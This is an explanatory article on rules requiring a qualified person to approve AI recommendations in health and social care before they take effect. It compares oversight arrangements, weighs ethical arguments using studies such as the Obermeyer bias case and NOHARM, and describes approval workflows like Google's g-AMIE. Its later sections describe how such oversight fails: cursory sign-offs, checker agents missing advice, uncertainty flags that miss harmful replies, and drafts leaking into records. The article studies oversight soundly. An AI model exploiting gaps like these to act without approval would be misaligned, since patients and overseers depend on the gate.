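# Requiring expert approval before acting on AI recommendations in health and social care

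## What does it mean to require approval before acting on an AI recommendation?

Approval before action is a rule that an AI recommendation in health or social care has no effect until a qualified person, the approver, accepts it. The recommendation might be a diagnosis, a treatment, a refusal of insurance cover or a number of hours of home help. The approver can also change or refuse it. Much of the writing on the subject uses the looser phrase "human in the loop", or "clinician in the loop" in medicine.

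*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis in *The BMJ*, describes a routine case. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound, finds a nodule and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the tool's output, the patient may receive unnecessary care that could do harm. Overriding the tool and keeping the original judgment is no easier, because the doctor then has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient's treatment starts late and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

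When deciding, the doctor can't know which of the two mistakes is the real danger. Toro-Tobon and colleagues use the case to argue that the rule shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The case also shows that, under the rule, the software's output doesn't affect the patient until the doctor decides what to do.

### Four arrangements

"Human in the loop" is too broad to serve as a definition. The American Medical Informatics Association's (AMIA) *Proposed Policy Positions* says that many people endorse the idea but few define it well. Researchers use the phrase both for someone who labels training examples for a learning system and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, cite those two uses as evidence of the confusion. They propose distinguishing cases where no decision would be made without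 the person from cases where the decision would still be made, but the person could have stopped or changed it.

Requiring approval is easy to confuse with allowing a veto. Baum and Laux point to an older scale of automation that separates the two. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At the next level up, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. If the human is too busy to respond, the computer does nothing when it needs approval but goes ahead when the human only has a veto.

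The key question about any arrangement is therefore what happens when staff do nothing. Most of the examples in this table come from *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026), which sorts hospital AI by how staff oversee it. The intensive-care example comes from Baum and Laux.

| Arrangement | If no member of staff does anything | Example |
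|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The recommendation has no effect | A clinician reviews an alert that a patient may be deteriorating, then decides on tests or treatment |
| A person watching who can interrupt | The action goes ahead | An intensive-care warning system ranks patients and raises alerts by itself; a clinician can override the ranking |
| Review after the fact | The action has already happened | A model starts outreach to patients; staff later check flagged or sampled cases |
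| Full automation | The action goes ahead, and staff see only the cases that the software hands over | A system reads charts for billing and passes on those that meet preset criteria |

The phrase "human on the loop" does not distinguish the middle two. Poursoltan and colleagues use it for staff who review cases after the software has acted. In a chart that accompanies its policy positions, AMIA uses it for a human who supervises and steps in if needed. Baum and Laux use it for both, and also for people who set limits on the system in advance. So when a hospital reports a "human on the loop", readers can't tell from the phrase whether a person could have stopped a given action before it reached the patient.

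Baum and Laux consider whether a person can intervene before an AI output takes effect, and whether the output needs that person's endorsement to take effect. Suppose an insurer's software drafts refusal letters during the day and holds them overnight. If the letters go out at eight in the morning unless somebody objects, staff have a veto. Staff have approval before action if each letter goes out only once somebody has signed it. The delay can be the same in both cases, so its length doesn't show which kind of control staff have.

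One system can also fall under several arrangements at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes but chooses its own route and brakes by itself in an emergency. Similarly, a hospital may require a doctor to approve any treatment that follows a deterioration alert, while nobody approves the alerts themselves or the absence of an alert for another patient. It can be true that a clinician approves every recommendation such a system makes, but that approval doesn't cover cases that never reach a clinician.

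Patients are not the approvers in any of these arrangements. Poursoltan and colleagues specify that the "human" in their scheme is a member of the health system's staff. A patient's consent to treatment is a separate requirement, which applies whether or not software contributed to the advice.

### What the approver is approving

The rule covers four kinds of decision. The most familiar is diagnosis and treatment, where the approver is usually a clinician who can see the patient, or at least the patient's scan.

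Many health insurers require prior authorisation, which is the insurer's permission for a treatment before the patient receives it. Software can compare the request with the insurer's criteria and suggest granting or refusing it. Prior authorisation is different from approval before action, which is a person's acceptance of the software's suggestion, but the two are easily confused because both involve agreement in advance. An insurer can require prior authorisation without approval before action by letting software refuse requests by itself. Where the insurer does have an approver, that person typically works from a file and has never met the patient.

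In social care, an agency may use a scoring tool to turn the answers from a home assessment into a weekly number of hours or a budget. The approver is the social worker or assessor, who can accept that figure or set a different one. Child and adult protection services may also use a score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. If a worker accepts a wrong score, a child can be left in danger or a family that did nothing wrong can be investigated.

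These decisions differ in how anyone would find out that the software was wrong. A biopsy can usually show whether a thyroid nodule was cancer, but no laboratory test can show whether a man who can no longer dress himself needs fourteen or twenty hours of help a week. The approver in social care is often judging what is fair or sufficient as well as what is true, which makes errors harder to define.

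The software differs as well. Three types are in use, and they give an approver different things to check.

Fixed-rule scoring tools follow rules that people wrote, such as adding points or suggesting a drug when a patient has a particular finding. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in kidney care, counts the "if-then" programs of the 1970s among the foundations of the field, the best known being MYCIN, a Stanford program for infections. The approval problem is the same for these tools, though many people would no longer call them AI. In principle, an approver can read the rules and see which one produced the result, if the organisation that owns the tool allows it.

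A trained prediction model has no such list. Developers fit it to past records or images, and it returns an estimate, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis. The approver sees a number or a coloured region on a scan. The thyroid tool in the BMJ case is presumably this kind of model.

Language models produce text, such as a draft reply to a patient's message or a summary of a long record. Poursoltan and colleagues list factual errors, omissions and unsupported statements among the problems to look for in such drafts. Omissions are harder to spot because a summary that leaves out an allergy reads as smoothly as one that includes it. An approver can find the gap only by knowing the patient or going back to the record.

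Outputs also vary in how much they have been checked before they reach the approver. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe diagnostic AI in radiology as regulated medical device software, whereas risk scores in emergency departments are often built in-house and unregulated, and generative tools in primary care are often unregulated general-purpose products. For some of these outputs, the approver may be the first person outside the development team to assess their quality.

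For all types of software, Baum and Laux also consider whether the approver could have formed the same judgement without the system. The thyroid doctor could, because the doctor had examined the nodule directly. A surgeon could not if they were operating through an augmented-reality display that marked tissue boundaries nobody could otherwise see. The surgeon's action is just as necessary to the outcome, but their judgement relies partly on the system's output, which makes it a weaker independent check.

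### Where the rule comes from

Hospitals already required senior staff to sign orders written by junior staff before they had AI software. In the US curriculum described in *Enter and Discuss Orders and Prescriptions (EPA 4)*, fourth-year medical students enter orders during their hospital rotations, and a supervising physician must co-sign every order. Residents, who have qualified and are training in a specialty, have more independence. *Residents or Consultants* explains that they are to write all routine orders for their patients, with appropriate supervision from the attending physician. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 3.a*, which applies to trainee medical physicists, defines co-signature as the formal process by which a qualified supervisor finalises a trainee's report, and leaves the supervisor fully responsible for the trainee's work.

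Supervision of a medical trainee loosens as the trainee improves. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues that trust in AI systems should be graduated in the same way and depend on the task, since a tool might be fit for one job and unfit for another. The comparison is good up to a point. A supervisor can ask a student why they chose a dose, and over some months learns what sort of mistakes that student makes, but an approver often has only a score with no reasons behind it. AMIA also warns that decision support that keeps learning after installation may drift in performance or give different answers at different times. Fifty good outputs from software that has since changed are therefore weaker evidence than what a supervisor learns from watching a resident handle fifty admissions.

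The other root is software that only gave advice. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* traces such programs to the 1970s and describes the traditional design, in which the software matches a patient's characteristics against a store of clinical knowledge and presents recommendations to a clinician, who decides. MYCIN worked this way. *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* describes how a physician who wanted advice on meningitis or a bloodstream infection answered the program's questions and supplied patient details and test results. No rule was needed to require approval before action, because the program could not treat anyone and a doctor had to write any prescription.

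*FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* describes a 1987 draft policy in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempted several groups of software from registration and notification before sale, including products that left an opportunity for competent human intervention. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the FDA's exception for expert systems as requiring "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs", which is close to a definition of approval before action. At that time, the FDA treated the doctor's presence as a reason to regulate the software lightly. Toro-Tobon and colleagues report that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization now all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, so the review has itself become the safeguard.

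Toro-Tobon and colleagues say that health care borrowed the human-in-the-loop approach from engineering. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes three origins of the term. In aviation, the human in the loop is a user who must prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, someone who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, someone whose responses help to train the model. Approval before action is closest to the weapons usage, though a hospital may well expect one doctor to do all three.

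### What an approver can do, and get wrong

An approver can accept, modify or override a recommendation. They can also escalate a doubtful case, which means passing it to someone more senior or to another body. Software can escalate too. Poursoltan and colleagues mention prediction models that return "I don't know" when their training data do not represent a case well enough.

Approving a recommendation in one case is a different job from being responsible for the AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. The radiologist overrides a single faulty output and changes the report, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool. A named responsible person is an identified individual who answers for a decision or for the safe running of the system behind it. The approver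 may be the named responsible person for the decision but often does not hold that role for the system.

An approver can make a false approval, which is accepting a wrong recommendation, or a false refusal, which is rejecting a correct one. The doctor makes a false approval by going along with the tool when the thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, and a false refusal by overriding the tool when the nodule is cancer. The terms describe the approver's response to the software's output, which may be the opposite of what the patient is told. For example, an insurer's reviewer who signs off a mistaken refusal of cover has made a false approval, even though the patient is refused cover.

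Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, stresses that this evidence can include people's own clinical judgement. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links the tendency particularly to time pressure and heavy workload. It separately describes how clinicians may grow less watchful when a model is rarely wrong, and so miss its few errors. A false approval can also happen without automation bias, when the evidence available at the time supported the recommendation and a careful doctor working without the software would have made the same mistake.

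A review is nominal if the approver signs without really examining the case. Abulibdeh and colleagues, in the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), describe "superficial reviews and cursory approvals". By Baum and Laux's test, such a signature is still a gate because no one can act on the recommendation without it. A hospital can therefore meet a requirement for approval before action even when nobody has looked at the scans.

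## What are the ethical risks of acting on a recommendation nobody has reviewed?

A recommendation can reach a patient unreviewed because no rule requires anyone to check it, or because the approver signed without looking. The patient faces the same risks either way. There are four main arguments for review. Software can repeat one error across thousands of patients. It can't take account of facts that nobody recorded. Its recommendations can contain value judgements that the patient should make. And patients can't contest a decision if nobody can state the reasons for it. Critics reply that where software is more accurate than doctors, making doctors review its recommendations will harm patients.

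### Repeated errors

A doctor with a bad habit can harm only that doctor's patients, but faulty software can harm far more people:

1. A health system runs the same software on all its patients.
2. If the software has a flaw, it will produce the same mistake for every patient whom the flaw affects.
3. Clinicians' mistakes differ from one clinician to the next, so they are less likely to fall on the same people.
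4. Therefore, somebody should review the software's recommendations before anyone acts on them.

A well-known case from the United States shows how many people such a mistake can affect. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give chronically ill people access to specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Slides from SCAN Health Plan, a US insurer, put the algorithm's reach at 70 million patients a year.

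The algorithm's designers used health spending as a stand-in to find the patients with the greatest medical need. Sicker people do tend to cost more, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because access to care is unequal. When a Black patient and a White patient had the same score, the Black patient was therefore likely to be considerably sicker.

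Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received the extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without the disparity the figure would have been 46.5%. According to NIHCM, a US health policy foundation, they reached this figure by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new version. The new version predicted a combination of costs and health, including how many active chronic conditions a patient would have. It reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though HealthExec reports 84%.

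The case is strong evidence that one design choice can disadvantage a whole group, but it supports checking results across groups of patients more than it supports approval before each action. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so by the designers' own measure it was working. A nurse might have noticed that one patient was sicker than her score suggested, but she couldn't have seen the same thing happening to Black patients elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues found the pattern by comparing the health of many patients who had the same score. Nobody would also have had a reason to look at a patient whose score was wrongly low.

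Many separate human decisions can disadvantage the same group, so the premise that clinicians' mistakes differ is only partly true. The spending gap, for example, arose in care that people had delivered and paid for. Software is also easier to correct once somebody has found the flaw. Changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the measured bias, whereas changing the habits of thousands of clinicians would probably take years.

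### Circumstances missing from the record

Some patients are exceptions to a rule that works well for most people, and the reason may not be in their records:

1. Software can use only information that somebody has supplied in a form it can process.
2. Some of the facts that make a patient an exception are missing from that information.
3. A clinician or social worker who meets the patient can discover those facts.
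4. Therefore, someone who has met the patient should review the recommendation.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small clot in the lung. The patient also has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut, which make blood thinners riskier. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners because that produced the best results in comparable patients. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs. The patient is stable and has told the doctor about past bad experiences with blood thinners.

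Clinical guidelines don't settle whether to treat such small clots, because the evidence is mixed. Pozzi and colleagues say that what patients report can be too specific to fit the software's diagnostic categories. They also accept that the doctor and the system might both be wrong, or each be partly right. They invented the patient and the software, with help from clinicians, so the example shows how a relevant fact could be missed but not how often this happens.

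Policy researcher Laura Davy makes a similar argument about social care in Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Her article responds to an Australian home-care algorithm that assessors can rarely overrule. Drawing on *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Michael Lipsky's 1980 study of frontline public services, she argues that rules are always incomplete, so assessors need discretion to respond to what they find. Applying the same rule to everyone is consistent but unfair to people whose needs don't fit the categories.

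The strength of this argument depends on who the reviewer is. A home assessor can notice that a woman who says she manages well has no food in the fridge. An insurer's reviewer who works from the same file as the software has no such advantage, so the argument gives little reason to think their approval would help.

Software may also come to miss less information. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a conversational system, questions patients itself. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports a study of 159 simulated consultations in which physicians judged AMIE's history-taking favourably 85% of the time, against 50% for human doctors. A system that asks good questions could have found out about the earlier trouble with blood thinners. It would still depend on what the patient chose to tell it, and real patients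 may withhold embarrassing facts that simulated patients have no reason to hide.

### Value judgements that belong to the patient

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that software which ranks treatments can bring back paternalism, the old practice in which the doctor decided what was good for the patient. Applied to unreviewed recommendations, the argument runs:

1. To rank treatments, software needs some standard for which outcomes are better.
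2. Patients disagree about this. One person with a terminal illness wants every extra month, and another wants to be comfortable at home.
3. The patient's own values should decide between them.
4. Therefore, nobody should act on a ranking until someone has found out what the patient wants.

McDougall's example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups. It ranked them by disease-free survival, which put length of life first for every patient. Doctors and patients could easily have missed this, because the ranking looked like a medical finding.

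McDougall argues that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. She rejects the alternative of having the doctor show the patient the finished list and discuss it, because she thinks that comes too late. She proposes "value-flexible" software, which would take in each patient's goals before ranking the options.

The bioethicist Ezio Di Nucci disagreed with McDougall, and *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) later revisited their exchange. Di Nucci objected that she had confused AI in general with machine learning and had overlooked how large data sets could make treatment more personal. His most relevant objection was that she had failed to separate evidence-based advice from decision-making. If Watson only advises, the patient and doctor remain free to choose something else.

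Di Nucci's objection is a good defence of Watson as IBM sold it, but it works only if somebody makes a decision after receiving the advice. When a hospital acts on a recommendation that nobody has reviewed, the advice and the decision are the same thing, so the objection doesn't help to justify unreviewed action.

McDougall's argument doesn't quite support approval by a doctor either, because it requires a conversation with the patient, and a doctor's signature isn't evidence that one took place. A doctor who approves the top-ranked treatment without asking the patient has applied the doctor's own values, or IBM's. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes an American Medical Association framework under which physicians remain responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals", but McDougall cites research that few health professionals consistently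 try to involve patients.

Recommendations that look purely factual can also contain value judgements. A tool that flags thyroid nodules needs a threshold for suspicion. A low threshold catches more cancers but also leads to more biopsies for healthy people, so setting it means deciding how much each outcome matters, which scans cannot determine.

### Decisions without reasons

An insurer tells a patient that it won't pay for an operation. If the letter says that she hasn't yet tried physiotherapy, she can send proof that she has. If it says only that her request scored 0.31, she has nothing to answer. In general terms:

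1. People should be able to contest decisions about their care.
2. To contest a decision effectively, they need to know the reasons for it.
3. With some software, nobody can state those reasons, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps the rules secret.
4. Therefore, a person who can give reasons should review the recommendation before anyone acts on it.

Pozzi and colleagues connect this to accountability, because a clinician who answers to a patient must be able to reconstruct why they chose a course of action. Who should take the blame if the decision was wrong is a separate question. Davy points out that eligibility criteria and funding rules are public, and argues that a score used to decide whether someone can safely stay at home should be at least as open.

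The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because an approver who can't see how the software produced its output can't give the reasons for it any better than the patient can. The endocrinologist in the *BMJ* case could say "I examined the nodule and it looked like a cyst", because that judgement came from the ultrasound, but an approver who simply accepted the score can say only that it was high. The approver might also make up a plausible reason afterwards, and the patient would then be contesting something that played no part in the decision.

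The evidence suggests that printing an explanation beside each output doesn't fully solve this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, reports on randomised studies in which clinicians worked through written cases. Biased AI made their performance worse, and explanations did not fully prevent the harm. If trained clinicians can't reliably use an explanation to spot a biased output, patients probably can't either.

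Reasons matter less when a test, such as a biopsy, can show that the decision was wrong. A man who wants more hours of home help has no such test, so he can only argue about the reasons. A proper explanation on appeal might still satisfy him. The need for reasons therefore supports approval in advance mainly where the harm would happen before an appeal could finish, such as when a carer stops coming long before the hearing.

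### When the software is more accurate

The case for review depends on reviewers preventing more harm than they cause. Clinicians who work without software also make mistakes, disagree with one another and treat some groups of patients worse than others. If software does better than they do, compulsory review could reintroduce some of those mistakes.

Suppose that software gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong, and an approver corrects half of them. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if the approver makes fewer than 25 false refusals among the 950 correct recommendations, or about one in 38. Suppose that better software gets only 10 cases wrong. An approver who still corrects half of these can afford fewer than five false refusals in 990, or about one in 198. In general, review reduces errors when

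*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that the approver corrects, and *f* is the share of correct ones that the approver replaces with a wrong decision. As software improves, approvers have to become more careful about overriding it just to avoid doing harm. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, however. Catching one fatal overdose could be worth many unnecessary blood tests.

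In the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that medicine is rapidly approaching the point where review does harm in taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Much of their case rests on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people and AI improved results where people were better than AI alone, but where AI was better, it made results worse than AI alone. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports a medical example from the essay, in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians using GPT-4.

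Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts tend to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than they are, and doctors who rely on software may lose the skills they need to check it.

Some of their evidence comes from real patients. Medical Economics describes a randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. The difference is impressive, but adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a measurable target. epocrates reports that nearly all the essay's other data come from written cases and simulations. It also notes that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors. Two of the four authors also have financial interests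 in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. His question reflects what he thinks patients prefer, but it isn't evidence about which option is safer. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, gives a better reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, where he argues that doing better on measurable tasks doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI decision support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians,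 so it doesn't refute a claim about AI working alone, but it does show that better scores aren't enough to establish that compulsory review causes deaths.

### A direct comparison

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared AI alone with doctors using AI on cases based on real requests for specialist advice. In April 2026, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, had a chat interface to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use any resource for the other two. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and an automated grader scored each plan against those ratings.

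The physicians did better with AI than without it, but they still scored below leading language models working alone. The chat transcripts suggest this was because they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case with the assistant and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. This means the doctors were contributing something the software lacked.

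This result counts against the assumption that a doctor's involvement makes the final decision better than the software's own. But the doctors wrote their own plans and consulted the software if they wanted to, so the result doesn't directly test approval before action. An approver would start with the software's complete plan and would have to delete a good suggestion to ignore it. Approval might therefore preserve more of what the software gets right than letting doctors consult it through a chat window.

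AI alone was also far from safe. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases in the main analysis contained an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and an approver who checks only the items the AI listed won't find them.

Other trials have found smaller differences or none. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case before the software compared their answers. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with traditional resources. AI alone scored 90%, not significantly different from the assisted clinicians. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but seeing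 its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. Whether a doctor's involvement makes results worse than the software's alone seems to depend a good deal on how the two work together.

### Which arguments survive

The argument from repeated errors would hold even if software became more accurate than doctors on average, because an average doesn't show who suffers the errors. Software that is wrong half as often as doctors could still make most of its mistakes on Black patients or people with rare diseases. A human approver could catch such mistakes, but so could another AI model. When Wu and colleagues had AI models review one another's answers, review by a model from a different company improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did, which suggests that the models' errors partly differ.

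The argument from missing circumstances is the most vulnerable to evidence that software gets better results. If software did better across all patients, including the exceptions, the facts it lacked would be causing less harm than the errors it avoided would have caused. A doctor could still help by recognising the exceptions, but only if usually right about which patients those were. Current comparisons reveal little about this. In Wu and colleagues' trial, the doctors worked from the same written case as the software and met no patients, so they could not have noticed anything that was missing from the text.

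The argument from values applies however accurate the software is. Even a perfect prediction that chemotherapy would give a patient four more months, three of them in hospital, would not settle whether she should have it. That also depends on her values, so someone has to ask her about them. Under McDougall's proposal, the software could ask. The argument therefore shows that the patient must be involved, but not that a doctor must approve the recommendation.

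The argument that people are owed reasons is strongest when the decision is about how to share out money or help. Many patients would accept an unexplained diagnosis from the most accurate source available, and they can often get a second test. But a man who has lost six hours of home care a week can't learn why from the tool's accuracy rate. Accuracy is also hard to define in social care, because it is hard to define what counts as an error.

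## How does an approval procedure work, step by step?

An approval procedure takes a recommendation from the software to an approver, shows the approver enough to judge it, holds the action until they decide, and keeps a record. In 2025, Google researchers built a complete example around AMIE, the company's medical interviewing system, and tested it with actors playing patients. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call this version g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE". It works as follows:

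1. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat. It asks about symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks more questions to narrow the list. At the end it summarises the patient's answers so that the patient can correct them.
2. A second AI agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains individual medical advice, the agent rewrites it, with up to three attempts. Individual medical advice means a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a drug, a test or a change of diet, tailored to that patient.
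3. A third agent turns the conversation into a structured note and a draft message, which tells the patient the likely diagnosis and what to do next.
4. A physician reads the note and the draft, edits them if necessary, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The patient should get no diagnosis or treatment plan until the physician authorises the message. The physician doesn't have to be online during the interview and can review the message later, which Vedadi and colleagues call asynchronous oversight.

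In one of the simulated cases, the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, a typical symptom of cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). g-AMIE's note left out the pain and, as a result, gave reasons for thinking cholecystitis less likely.

### What sends a case to review

g-AMIE sends every case to a physician, so the patient with abdominal pain gets a review however confident the software was. Reviewing everything is expensive, and other systems send only some cases. They then need a way to choose which ones.

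One approach is to have a professional step in only when the software detects uncertainty. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, describes a trial in which outpatients talked to an audio chatbot and a nurse stepped in whenever the software flagged a reply as uncertain. Among the 2,164 patients analysed, those who used the chatbot were more satisfied than those who dealt only with nurses. But the software failed to flag six of the 40 replies that a later check found to be uncertain or potentially harmful, so no nurse saw them to correct them.

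This kind of trigger works only if software is less confident when it is wrong. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE on real patients and found no association between its confidence and its accuracy. The missing abdominal pain would be especially hard to catch this way, since losing a symptom gives the software no basis for reporting lower confidence.

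Another way is to sort cases by topic or risk. Included Health (2026), a US healthcare company, describes an assistant that divides patients' questions into standard, high-risk and emergency tiers, and passes the riskier ones to clinicians. During a seven-week pilot, staff also read every clinical conversation daily, but they reviewed answers to standard questions only after patients had received them.

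Sorting cases depends on knowing what each one is about. Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients and patients with mental health complaints, but one of each still reached the chat. In both cases, the reason for the visit on the chart differed from what the patient wanted to discuss.

### What the approver sees

Google's researchers asked ten outpatient physicians to help design the review screen. All ten wanted a SOAP note, a standard format with separate sections for what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the assessment, and the plan. They also wanted the full conversation, so the final screen shows the transcript beside the note and the draft message.

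In the abdominal pain case, the physician has to check the note against the transcript of the conversation. The note lists no pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranks cholecystitis lower, which gives a physician who reads only the note no reason to object. Checking the transcript adds time, and g-AMIE's notes were already much longer than the ones clinicians wrote.

A study at two clinics in Nigeria suggests that judging care from documents can be misleading. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), health workers drafted care plans and could revise them after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read some of the notes rated the assisted plans more favourably, but physicians who examined and treated the same patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment decisions. Perhaps the software improved the notes more than the care.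 An approver who has only the notes, as insurers' reviewers usually do, can't easily tell better notes from better care.

The material also has to reach the person with authority over the decision. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, 26 of the 100 patients had appointments with residents, who had to develop the final plan under a senior physician's oversight. The researchers sent AMIE's transcript to the resident but not to the senior physician, because they couldn't predict who that would be.

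AMIA suggests describing this part of the process by asking who starts the request, who receives the output, how the software presents it, and whether clinicians accept, modify or override it. Many hospitals could presumably answer the last question from their records, but the other three would take some investigation.

### The approver's choices

An approver should be able to accept, change, refuse or escalate a recommendation, and also to see the patient. On g-AMIE's screen, the physician could press one button to send the message, with or without changes, or another to request a follow-up consultation.

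If the physician notices the missing pain, they can correct the note and rewrite the message to recommend a scan, but they can't order the scan from the screen or ring the patient with a quick question. When Vedadi and colleagues interviewed seven of the reviewing physicians, the physicians asked to be able to call patients directly, order laboratory tests and imaging, and make emergency referrals, including calling an ambulance. Without those options, a physician who wants one more fact must either send a message they aren't sure about or ask for a new consultation, and a busy physician may well send the message.

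Editing took the most effort. The interviewed physicians found it mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at the same time. Similar problems occur with real messages. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) describes how researchers used 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system to compare AI drafts with what physicians would write. According to Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. According to Patient Care Online (2026), the study didn't prospectively measure clinicians' time, so the extra work is an estimate.

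Even good drafts may not save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 cases and rated them about as good as their own. They saved little or no time overall, because they were responsible for the reports and so had to verify everything. Three physicians is a tiny sample, and one of them disliked the drafts much more than the others did. But the explanation is plausible, because checking a report properly means going back to the records the physician would have used to write it.

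An approval procedure needs somewhere to escalate unresolved cases. ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. In home care, a social worker who doubts a proposed budget might need a second home visit or a manager who can authorise more hours. If neither is available, the social worker can only accept the figure or leave the case open.

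### Keeping the action behind the gate

The rule works only if the recommendation can't take effect by another route. In g-AMIE, the physician approves the final message but not the conversation before it. During that conversation, only a second AI agent checks what the patient reads. If that agent fails to catch a piece of advice, the patient gets it before any physician has seen the case. AMIA holds that humans, not only a second AI, should review a system's explanations and documentation.

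People can bypass the approval step too. In the g-AMIE trial, clinicians in the comparison groups had to follow the same rule against giving advice. One physician, at the end of a chat with an actor about the dose of an epilepsy drug during pregnancy, promised to order blood tests before the reviewing physician had confirmed the plan. In a hospital, a nurse could do the same by telling an anxious patient what the software suggested.

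AI output can also bypass approval through the medical record. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, one participant warned that letting AI write patients' histories straight into permanent records without human oversight would cause "terrible mistakes" if it happened often enough. Suppose g-AMIE's note about the abdominal pain patient went into the record while the message was still waiting for approval. An emergency doctor who opened the record that night could read that cholecystitis was unlikely and act on it. The hospital would need to keep the draft out of the record or mark it clearly as unapproved.

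Software that can place orders or send referrals also needs a technical barrier. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a layer of fixed rules that checks each action before it takes effect, records a decision on it, and can automatically reduce what the AI is allowed to do. The system is a proof of concept, built on a research database and not used in live care. A layer like this could block any order that lacks an approver's signature, but it couldn't check whether the approval was correct.

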